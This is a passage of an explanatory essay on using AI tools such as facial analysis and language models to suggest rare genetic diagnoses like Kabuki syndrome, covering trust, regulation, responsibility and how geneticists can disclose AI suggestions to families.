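*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* points out that a physician may also wrongly reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with what she knows. The paper recommends basing trust on tests of the model's accuracy and on studies of how using it affects medical decisions. This is probably the best policy for common diseases. For a disease with five known patients, there may be too little evidence of either kind. That gives a physician more reason to look at the explanation, but the same lack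 of evidence makes the explanation harder to trust.

### When a genetic test confirms the suggestion

Much of this disagreement seems irrelevant if a genetic test can confirm the diagnosis. If the girl has a *KMT2D* variant that the laboratory classifies as pathogenic under the ACMG/AMP criteria, and her features fit, she has Kabuki syndrome whether LIRICAL, a neural network or a relative suggested it. The geneticist needs only enough confidence in the tool to order the test, which is much less than she would need to make a diagnosis.

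Confirming the model's suggestion with a test works for many patients, but not when the test is inconclusive. Hallowell and colleagues note that DNA testing finds no known disorder in many families. Specialists then have to diagnose from the patient's features, sometimes by discussing the case at a conference. If they use a facial analysis score, it becomes part of the evidence for the diagnosis, so they need to know how reliable it is. The same is true when a disease has no confirmatory test.

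The genetic test may also not be independent of the tool. Researchers use facial analysis to help decide whether uncertain variants cause disease. If a variant was reclassified partly because of a high facial score, it can't fully confirm that score.

Confirmatory testing also can't reveal which cases the tool missed if clinicians test only the patients the tool selects. Suppose a clinic can afford exomes for 40 of 100 children and uses a facial analysis tool to choose them. Every diagnosis among the 40 might be correct, but nobody would know how many of the other 60 had a genetic disease. The clinic could roughly estimate this by reserving a few exomes for children picked at random from those with low scores.

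Clinics may well use facial analysis to decide which patients should have exome sequencing first, and in some cases in place of genetic testing. Some of the people Hallowell and colleagues interviewed hoped for both uses. They thought facial analysis would be particularly useful in poorer countries and rural areas with few specialists or too little money for sequencing. Physicians in these places would also find it hardest to check the tool's suggestions.

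### Interviews with people who build and use facial analysis tools

In *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an earlier paper on the same interviews, Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) examined what would make such a tool trustworthy. They invited 47 people and interviewed 20 in March and April 2019. About half were clinical geneticists, and others included data scientists, industry representatives and a spokesperson for a patient support group. Most belonged to a consortium that shares facial images for research.

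Interviewees wanted proof that the tools work, but differed on what would count. One said a good randomised trial would be enough, as it would be for a new heart drug. Another compared the software to a stethoscope, which they trusted after nearly 40 years of use, but also thought users should have a reasonable idea of how a machine works. Several wanted to know more about how the algorithms worked and which patients' data they were trained on. A small group thought understanding the algorithm wasn't essential, and one said many clinical experts are "black boxes too" who can hardly explain their suggestions.

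A data scientist expected clinicians to accept the software when it agreed with them and to struggle when it didn't. Trust based on agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. If a geneticist and a tool agree about 80 of 100 patients, she may come to trust it because of those 80, but its advice could only change her mind about the other 20. The data scientist suggested running a new tool alongside existing methods for a while. The clinic could then use genetic results to check how often the tool was right when it and the geneticist disagreed.

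The interviewees also said that clinicians need to trust a tool's developers, and many were suspicious of large technology companies. One avoided working closely with companies so that families wouldn't wonder whose interests came first. Others thought health services needed commercial investment, but wanted assurance that companies tested their products properly and handled data well. Some said health services should share in the benefits if their patients' data helped to develop a product.

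Most interviewees wanted a clinician to check the tool's output and make the diagnosis, and several saw genetic testing as a backup. One experienced geneticist said the software wasn't yet good enough, and that it took experience to recognise this. The geneticist added that in 10 to 15 years, when such specialists had retired, users who trusted the software blindly might make wrong diagnoses. Hallowell and colleagues are similarly concerned in the 2023 paper that if specialists lose their skills because they rely on these tools, there may be nobody left who can check the tools' output.

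The interviews can't show how common these opinions are. Most of the interviewees also had a professional interest in the technology, and they spoke several years before language models became common in medicine.

### What regulators require

Regulators require less understanding than Rudin would like. In the United States, some software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition of the exemption is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. This condition applies to the software and doesn't require every physician to learn how it works. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its results.

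With a language model, it isn't obvious what "the basis" for a recommendation is. If the model gives reasons and references for suggesting Kabuki syndrome, the geneticist can review the medical evidence and reach her own conclusion. In that sense she can review a basis for the recommendation, even if the model relied on the words "query Kabuki" in the referral letter. She would need a faithful explanation to discover that it had relied on them.

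Haas and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which often include clinical ones. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Neither article requires a physician to follow the calculation inside a neural network.

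Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028, so a hospital should check which date applies before planning around it.

A single accuracy figure for hundreds of diseases would be of limited help to a geneticist, even if the developer measured it carefully. She should check the instructions for how many patients with the disease in question the tool was tested on. If there were only five, the tool's accuracy for that disease is still largely unknown.

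### Who is responsible when the advice is wrong

Some ethicists argue that physicians can't be responsible for the results of algorithms they don't understand, which would leave nobody clearly responsible for a mistake. Durán and Jongsma disagree, because physicians use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still accountable for how they use them. The comparison is fair as long as the physician knows the tool's main weaknesses, as she would be expected to know a scanner's.

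Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI with clinical practice guidelines and reject the claim that using opaque AI prevents a physician from exercising due diligence. A physician can responsibly follow a guideline without rereading every study behind it, though she still has to judge whether it suits her patient. They also point out that many critics treat the use of an opaque tool as if the tool made the decision alone, whereas a geneticist who examines a patient and orders a test hasn't handed the decision to the model.

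These arguments are about who should be responsible, so they can't be used to predict how a court would judge a physician who followed wrong advice or overrode correct advice. But they suggest that some decisions are easier to defend than others. If a tool suggests Kabuki syndrome and the geneticist orders exome sequencing, the girl's symptoms can justify the test, however accurate the tool is. If she cancels the sequencing because the tool found nothing, she is relying on its ability to rule out diseases for which its training data may include only a handful of patients.

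## Telling patients and families about an AI-assisted diagnosis

Suppose a tool ranks Kabuki syndrome first for the two-year-old girl, and the geneticist then orders exome sequencing. The geneticist can tell the parents that she used AI, that it suggested Kabuki syndrome, and why she agrees or disagrees. The parents could easily learn only part of this. They might sign a form stating that the clinic uses AI without learning what it suggested for their daughter, or see a printout with Kabuki syndrome at the top without learning whether the geneticist agrees.

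Glenning and Gualtieri (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, suggest that clinicians consider covering all of this in the report or visit summary when AI plays a significant part in a diagnosis. Their advice is about scans, but it applies equally well to a syndrome suggested by AI.

### What the law requires

Most current laws deal only with the fact that a physician used AI. Texas Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review all records created with AI, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill. It took effect on September 1, 2025. Practitioners who break the rules face financial penalties, and repeat offenders can lose their licence, according to *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, published by the medical liability insurer TMLT. A second Texas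 law, House Bill 149, requires providers to inform patients or their guardians, such as the parents of a two-year-old, about the use of AI.

Senate Bill 1188 doesn't specify how physicians should disclose AI use, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, so a line on a form might be enough. It's also unclear whether a geneticist "uses" AI when a laboratory ranks variants with software she never sees.

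Italy's Law 132/2025 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) has been in force since 10 October 2025. Article 7 gives the person concerned a right to be informed about the use of AI and leaves every medical decision to physicians. The article doesn't specify who must inform the patient, when, or in how much detail. Under Article 3, the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, so lawyers could argue about how much a hospital has to do.

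A 2021 French law goes further by requiring health professionals to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis or treatment and to give them the interpretation of its result (Fasan, 2025, *L'intelligenza artificiale nella relazione di cura*). If the software suggested Kabuki syndrome, a French geneticist would presumably have to tell the patient about that suggestion as well as the use of AI.

The AI Act itself gives these parents limited rights. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. This would cover a hospital chatbot that asks the parents about their daughter's symptoms, but not a tool that only the geneticist sees. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that significantly affect them, but only for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as software for triaging emergency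 patients. Diagnostic tools usually count as high-risk because they are medical devices, not because they are listed in Annex III, so Article 86 usually doesn't cover them.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed some of the rules for high-risk systems, which may also delay Article 86 in practice. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* that the postponed rules now apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

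None of these provisions specifically requires a physician to tell a patient why she agrees or disagrees with an AI. Ordinary consent rules come closer, because they require the physician to explain why she is proposing a test.

### How much to disclose

A sensible ethical rule is to tell patients more about an AI the more it influenced their care. If the geneticist suspected Kabuki syndrome as soon as she saw the girl and the tool also listed it, a brief mention is enough, since she would have ordered exome sequencing anyway. If she hadn't thought of the syndrome until the tool listed it, she should tell the parents that the tool is the reason for the test.

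Parents most need to be told when a physician is considering cancelling exome sequencing because the AI tool found nothing. If cancelling is a mistake, no later result would reveal it, and parents who knew the reason might ask for the test anyway.

The main objection to telling families about AI is that physicians don't disclose every tool they use. A geneticist doesn't normally tell parents that she checked a textbook or searched a database, and few families have heard of Exomiser, even if it ranked their child's variants. If every piece of software needed a notice, parents would soon stop reading the notices.

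This objection is a good reason to avoid blanket notices, but a weak reason not to tell parents about a suggestion that changed their child's care. If a colleague had recognised the syndrome, the geneticist would probably mention the colleague. Facial analysis can also mean sending the child's photograph to a company's software, which some parents would refuse whatever the result. Parents may find out anyway. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, point out that patients are increasingly likely to come across AI risk scores as laws open medical records to them. It would be better for parents to hear about the software from the geneticist than to discover it through an online note such as "Face2Gene: Kabuki syndrome?"

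How much an AI tool influences a diagnosis isn't a perfect guide to how much to tell families about it. Software that ranks genetic variants has a large influence, because specialists usually examine only the top few, but parents can do very little with the knowledge that it was used. A sentence in the laboratory's consent form is probably enough.

### How disclosure affects trust

Telling patients that AI was used has a downside if they trust their physician less afterwards. Rossi and colleagues surveyed 1,185 US adults in mid-2024 about six imagined decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy or a colonoscopy. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a simple risk calculator, or a doctor using AI. The table compares the answers with those for the doctor who used a risk calculator.

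| Source of the recommendation | Odds of trusting rather than distrusting it | Odds of being likely rather than unlikely to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1.35 times as high | 0.88 times (not significant) |
| Doctor with AI | 0.59 times | 0.84 times |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough comparison between a doctor with AI and a doctor alone. The odds of trusting the doctor were 0.44 times as high with AI. If 80 of every 100 people who took a side trusted the doctor alone, about 64 would trust the doctor with AI. The odds of following the advice hardly changed, at 0.95 times as high. Rossi and colleagues write that AI did not change people's intentions. That seems right compared with a doctor alone, but people were slightly less likely to follow the advice of a doctor with AI than that of a doctor using a risk calculator.

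The survey's wording may explain part of the drop in trust. Participants read that risk calculators use simple maths and can easily explain their predictions, while AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". They may have been reacting to the lack of an explanation as much as to AI. If so, a geneticist who can show parents LIRICAL's bars might lose less trust than one who has only a neural network's score, but the survey didn't test this.

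How the physician uses the AI also matters. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) had 489 people in Germany imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in the eye images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. People who read about a suggested diagnosis also felt more strongly that their individual circumstances would be overlooked. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the two types of support.

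A second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust only if the doctor looked at it at the same time as the images. If the doctor had assessed the images first, trust was as high as when the AI only highlighted features.

A geneticist who formed her own opinion before opening the tool has a good reason to tell the parents that she did. But they may find this more reassuring than they should, because in the facial analysis trial, answering first didn't protect geneticists from being misled by wrong suggestions.

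Facts about the tool can reassure people too. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, people were more willing to use an AI device if they read that it performed well, that regulators had approved it or that a health professional oversaw it. In a randomised trial of skin cancer apps, *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, trust averaged about 77 when a dermatologist supervised the AI and 66 when the AI worked alone.

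Geneticists should be especially careful with performance figures. Parents who hear that a tool is 80% accurate will assume that the figure applies to their daughter, even if the developers tested it on very few patients with Kabuki syndrome.

### What patients say in interviews and focus groups

Patients are divided about AI in their own care. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) asked 51 Belgian men with prostate cancer whether they would be willing to use a tool that helps decide who needs a biopsy. Twenty-three were willing, 23 were uncertain and five were unwilling, although most agreed that AI could improve diagnosis. Those who hesitated worried most about losing human contact.

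The team also interviewed 16 patients, individually or in groups. Some wanted more information so they could take part in decisions, while others preferred to leave decisions to their physician. A physician can't tell in advance which a patient will prefer, so she should ask.

*Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour session in which 17 patients and relatives rated their comfort with different uses of AI from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 3.94 for software that prompts a doctor to offer a test, which is close to what happens when a tool suggests Kabuki syndrome, and 4.00 for a radiologist confirming something AI had spotted. It was only 1.68 for an AI-generated "virtual human" that tells a patient about a new diagnosis without the physician present. Eleven of the 17 had a master's or doctoral degree, so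 other patients may feel differently, but probably few parents would want to learn about a Kabuki syndrome diagnosis this way.

*Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with nine patients and 16 clinicians at two English hospitals that had tried AI on heart scans. The patients were much more worried than the clinicians that doctors would come to accept AI results without checking them. The clinicians considered their own diagnoses better than the AI's and relied on them when the two disagreed. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that the patients' worry was reasonable.

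Many families may not know that physicians use AI for diagnosis. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a survey of patients at a US safety-net hospital, 43% of respondents had heard of this use. Only 5% of the people contacted replied, so the figure is rough.

Very little of this research involves rare diseases. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* surveyed 74 parents and 41 patients, but mostly about their own use of AI. One parent wrote that they would not trust a provider who used AI as more than "a source of an idea to consider", which is roughly how the German geneticists described using Face2Gene. Researchers still need to ask parents who have waited years for a diagnosis how they would view an AI suggestion. These parents may welcome it more than a healthy adult imagining a biopsy would, or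 they may be warier if they have already had two or three wrong diagnoses.

### Whether physicians can explain the output

*Physician Understanding, Explainability, and Trust in a Hypothetical Machine Learning Risk Calculator* (Diprose, Buist and colleagues, 2020) was an early study of this question. The team showed physicians three outputs from an imaginary risk calculator, two of them with explanations. Of the 1,315 physicians contacted, 170 responded. Those who felt they understood an output also tended to trust it and to feel able to explain it to a patient. Most (88%) preferred to have an explanation. The physicians did not explain any outputs to patients during the study, so it measured their confidence in explaining them but not how well they could do it.

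Later work gives some reason to doubt that confidence. In one study, ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood AI outputs. The physicians Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed expected to do more interpreting and explaining because of AI. One radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know", which leaves the physician to convey the uncertainty.

A proper test would have physicians explain a real output to parents and then check what the parents understood. No such study seems to exist for rare disease tools.

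GestaltMatcher's scores aren't probabilities, so a geneticist who tells parents "it gave her 42%" is misinforming them. Showing them a saliency map may be worse, because parents who see their daughter's eyebrows in red might reasonably conclude that the eyebrows are abnormal.

It is useful for parents to know what information the tool had, what it suggested, how often such suggestions are wrong (if that is known), and what the geneticist has checked herself. They don't need to know how a neural network works.

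### Before the test

The conversation below is invented, and no trial has tested it as a whole. Most of it follows ordinary genetic counselling, in which a counsellor finds out what the family already knows, goes through the possible results before anyone takes a sample, and leaves the decision to the family.

The geneticist starts by asking the parents what they think is going on and what worries them most. She also asks how much they want to hear about possibilities that may turn out to be wrong. Some parents want the name of every disease under consideration, while others would rather not spend two months reading about a syndrome their daughter may not have. If the parents don't want a name, she can say that she suspects a genetic condition and that the test looks for many of them. She should warn them that the name may appear on the test request or in the online notes.

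These parents want to know the name of their daughter's condition. The geneticist starts by describing what she has seen: "She's small for her age, her muscles are floppy, and she has little raised pads on her fingertips. Together those make me think of a condition called Kabuki syndrome."

Then she explains the AI's part. "I also used a computer program that compares her photograph with photographs of children who have genetic conditions. It put Kabuki syndrome first and Noonan syndrome second. It gives a list for every child, even a healthy one, so I treat the list as a suggestion. It had no information about her fingertips." If the program gave her the idea for the diagnosis, she should tell the parents so, rather than present its result as a second opinion that agreed with hers. The remark about the fingertips may also ease the worry that AI overlooks what is particular to a patient,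 although nobody has tested this.

If the geneticist thinks Noonan syndrome is more likely, she can tell the parents that the program ranked Kabuki syndrome first, explain which features made her disagree, and add that exome sequencing covers both. She needn't discuss the other 28 syndromes on the list. A good rule is to mention a suggestion if it changed her plans or if the parents are likely to find it in the record.

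The parents will want to know how sure the doctor is. She shouldn't pass on the tool's score unless it is a calibrated probability. She can instead give her own estimate and make clear that it is one: "If I saw ten children like your daughter, I'd guess that about five would have it." *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions* (2011), a review of experiments by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, found that people understood counts like this better than percentages. Her estimate would be much lower if she had little evidence besides the photograph, because the syndrome is so rare.

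Before the parents agree to exome sequencing, the geneticist should explain that it may find a cause, find nothing, or find a change in a gene that nobody can interpret yet. An uncertain result is much harder to explain to people who were expecting a yes or a no. She also tells them that a normal result would not completely rule out Kabuki syndrome. The test can also find something unrelated, such as a raised risk of cancer, and parents can often choose beforehand whether to hear about that. Testing the parents too can reveal that one of them is not a biological parent.

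To finish, the geneticist asks the parents to explain the plan in their own words, perhaps as they would to the girl's grandmother. Studies in other areas of care mostly support this technique, called teach-back. If the mother says, "The computer found Kabuki and the blood test is to make sure," the geneticist knows to explain the uncertainty again. She and the parents also agree on who will call them with the result and roughly when.

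### After the result

If the laboratory finds a pathogenic variant in *KMT2D* and the girl's features fit, the geneticist can say directly, "She has Kabuki syndrome. The gene test shows it, and it matches what we see in her." The program's ranking no longer matters much, and dwelling on it could make the parents think a computer made the diagnosis. They will probably have more urgent questions, and the geneticist can tell them which checks their daughter needs, such as heart, kidney and hearing tests, and where to find other families. If blood tests don't find the variant in either parent, the chance that another child will have the syndrome is low but not zero, because a parent can carry the variant only in some egg or sperm cells.

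Parents often take in little after hearing the name of a disease, so counsellors usually follow up with a letter and a second appointment. The letter is a good place for a sentence or two on the AI's role, as Glenning and Gualtieri suggest for visit summaries.

Some parents will take a negative result to mean that their daughter is healthy, and others will keep believing she has Kabuki syndrome because "the computer said so". The geneticist can tell them, "We haven't found the cause, but that doesn't mean there isn't one. This result makes Kabuki syndrome less likely, but it doesn't rule it out." She then explains the next steps, which might be a methylation test now and another look at the stored data in a year or two.

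If the methylation test doesn't show the Kabuki pattern either, she should tell them plainly that the program's suggestion now looks wrong. She should also correct the notes, because otherwise "possible Kabuki syndrome" may stay in the record for years, and the next physician or language model could take it as evidence. Santangelo and colleagues consider it part of basic competence with these tools to document whether a clinician relied on an AI or overrode it.

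An uncertain result is the hardest to explain. A physician can accurately say, "We found a change in the gene for Kabuki syndrome, but the laboratory doesn't know yet whether it's harmful." Adding "and the program also thought it was Kabuki" would be a mistake, because the parents would hear two pieces of evidence that agree and conclude that the diagnosis is settled.

Parents may read more into an uncertain result than they were told. In *The Counsellees' View of an Unclassified Variant in BRCA1/2* (2008), Vos, Otten and colleagues interviewed 24 people with uncertain variants in two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Two-thirds correctly remembered the result as uninformative, but 79% still took it to mean they had a genetic predisposition to cancer. The study was small and didn't involve children or AI, but it suggests that the geneticist should ask parents what they think the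 result means, not just whether they remember it.

She can then go through the help the girl can have in the meantime. The parents also need to know whether the clinic will contact them if the laboratory reclassifies the variant or whether they have to call and ask, because each side can easily assume that the other will get in touch.

### Families who bring their own AI suggestion

Sometimes parents use the AI themselves. Globes' *כך מסייעת בינה מלאכותית למטופלים לפענח תעלומות רפואיות* (2026), a Hebrew version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a mother who used Face2Gene in 2025. The tool suggested trichorhinophalangeal syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the hair, nose and bones, and genetic tests confirmed it. The case shows that a family's suggestion can be right, but it can't show how often, because parents whose suggestions were wrong seldom make the news.

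In the survey of 115 rare disease patients and parents from late 2025 and early 2026, 63 had used generative AI for something related to the disease, and 28 had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. Only 11 said it had contributed to a formal diagnosis, but most of the 115 could not have used ChatGPT while they were searching, because just 22 had received their diagnosis since 2023. If all 11 were among those 22, AI would have contributed to half of the recent diagnoses. The share among all families is probably much lower, because the respondents came from patient organisations and three-quarters had a university degree.

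Many families don't tell clinicians what they learn from AI. In the survey, 90 people had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician. That presumably includes the 52 who had never used AI, which leaves 38 of the 63 users, or 60%. Of the 23 who had discussed it, 14 found the clinician supportive and nine found the clinician sceptical. Most participants in a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also hadn't told their physicians that they used AI for health advice.

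The simplest remedy is to ask the family what they have found. A geneticist might say, "A lot of parents look things up or ask a chatbot. Did you find anything that seemed to fit?" This takes a minute, and the family may mention a clinical feature that nobody has recorded.

If the parents name a disease that an AI suggested, the physician should find out what they gave it. If they gave a chatbot the clinic's own letter, with "query Kabuki" in it, its suggestion of Kabuki syndrome adds nothing. A suggestion based on the parents' own description of how their daughter eats, sleeps and moves deserves more attention, because it may reflect information that the clinic's tools never had. The physician can then look for the features of the disease, as she would if a colleague had suggested it.

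She should read any genetic report herself rather than rely on a chatbot's summary. One parent in the survey caught a chatbot mistaking one type of variant for another, and another received references that mixed up real authors, titles and journals. These parents knew enough to notice the errors, but someone who has just learned what a variant is would probably miss them.

If the disease fits the child's features reasonably well, the geneticist can order a test and credit the parents with the idea. If it doesn't, she should tell them which features she would expect to see and what would change her mind. A chatbot given only the information that a child is short and late to talk can list rare syndromes even when the child is healthy, so not every suggestion justifies exome sequencing.

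Dismissing a suggestion without looking into it is riskier. The survey's researchers think rare disease families often experience what philosophers call "epistemic injustice", which means being given less credit than they deserve as sources of knowledge. One parent, whose son was diagnosed before these tools existed, thought AI would have helped them to "push harder against the doctors who were dismissing his symptoms". These parents had correctly noticed the symptoms without AI, and the doctors could have listened to them.
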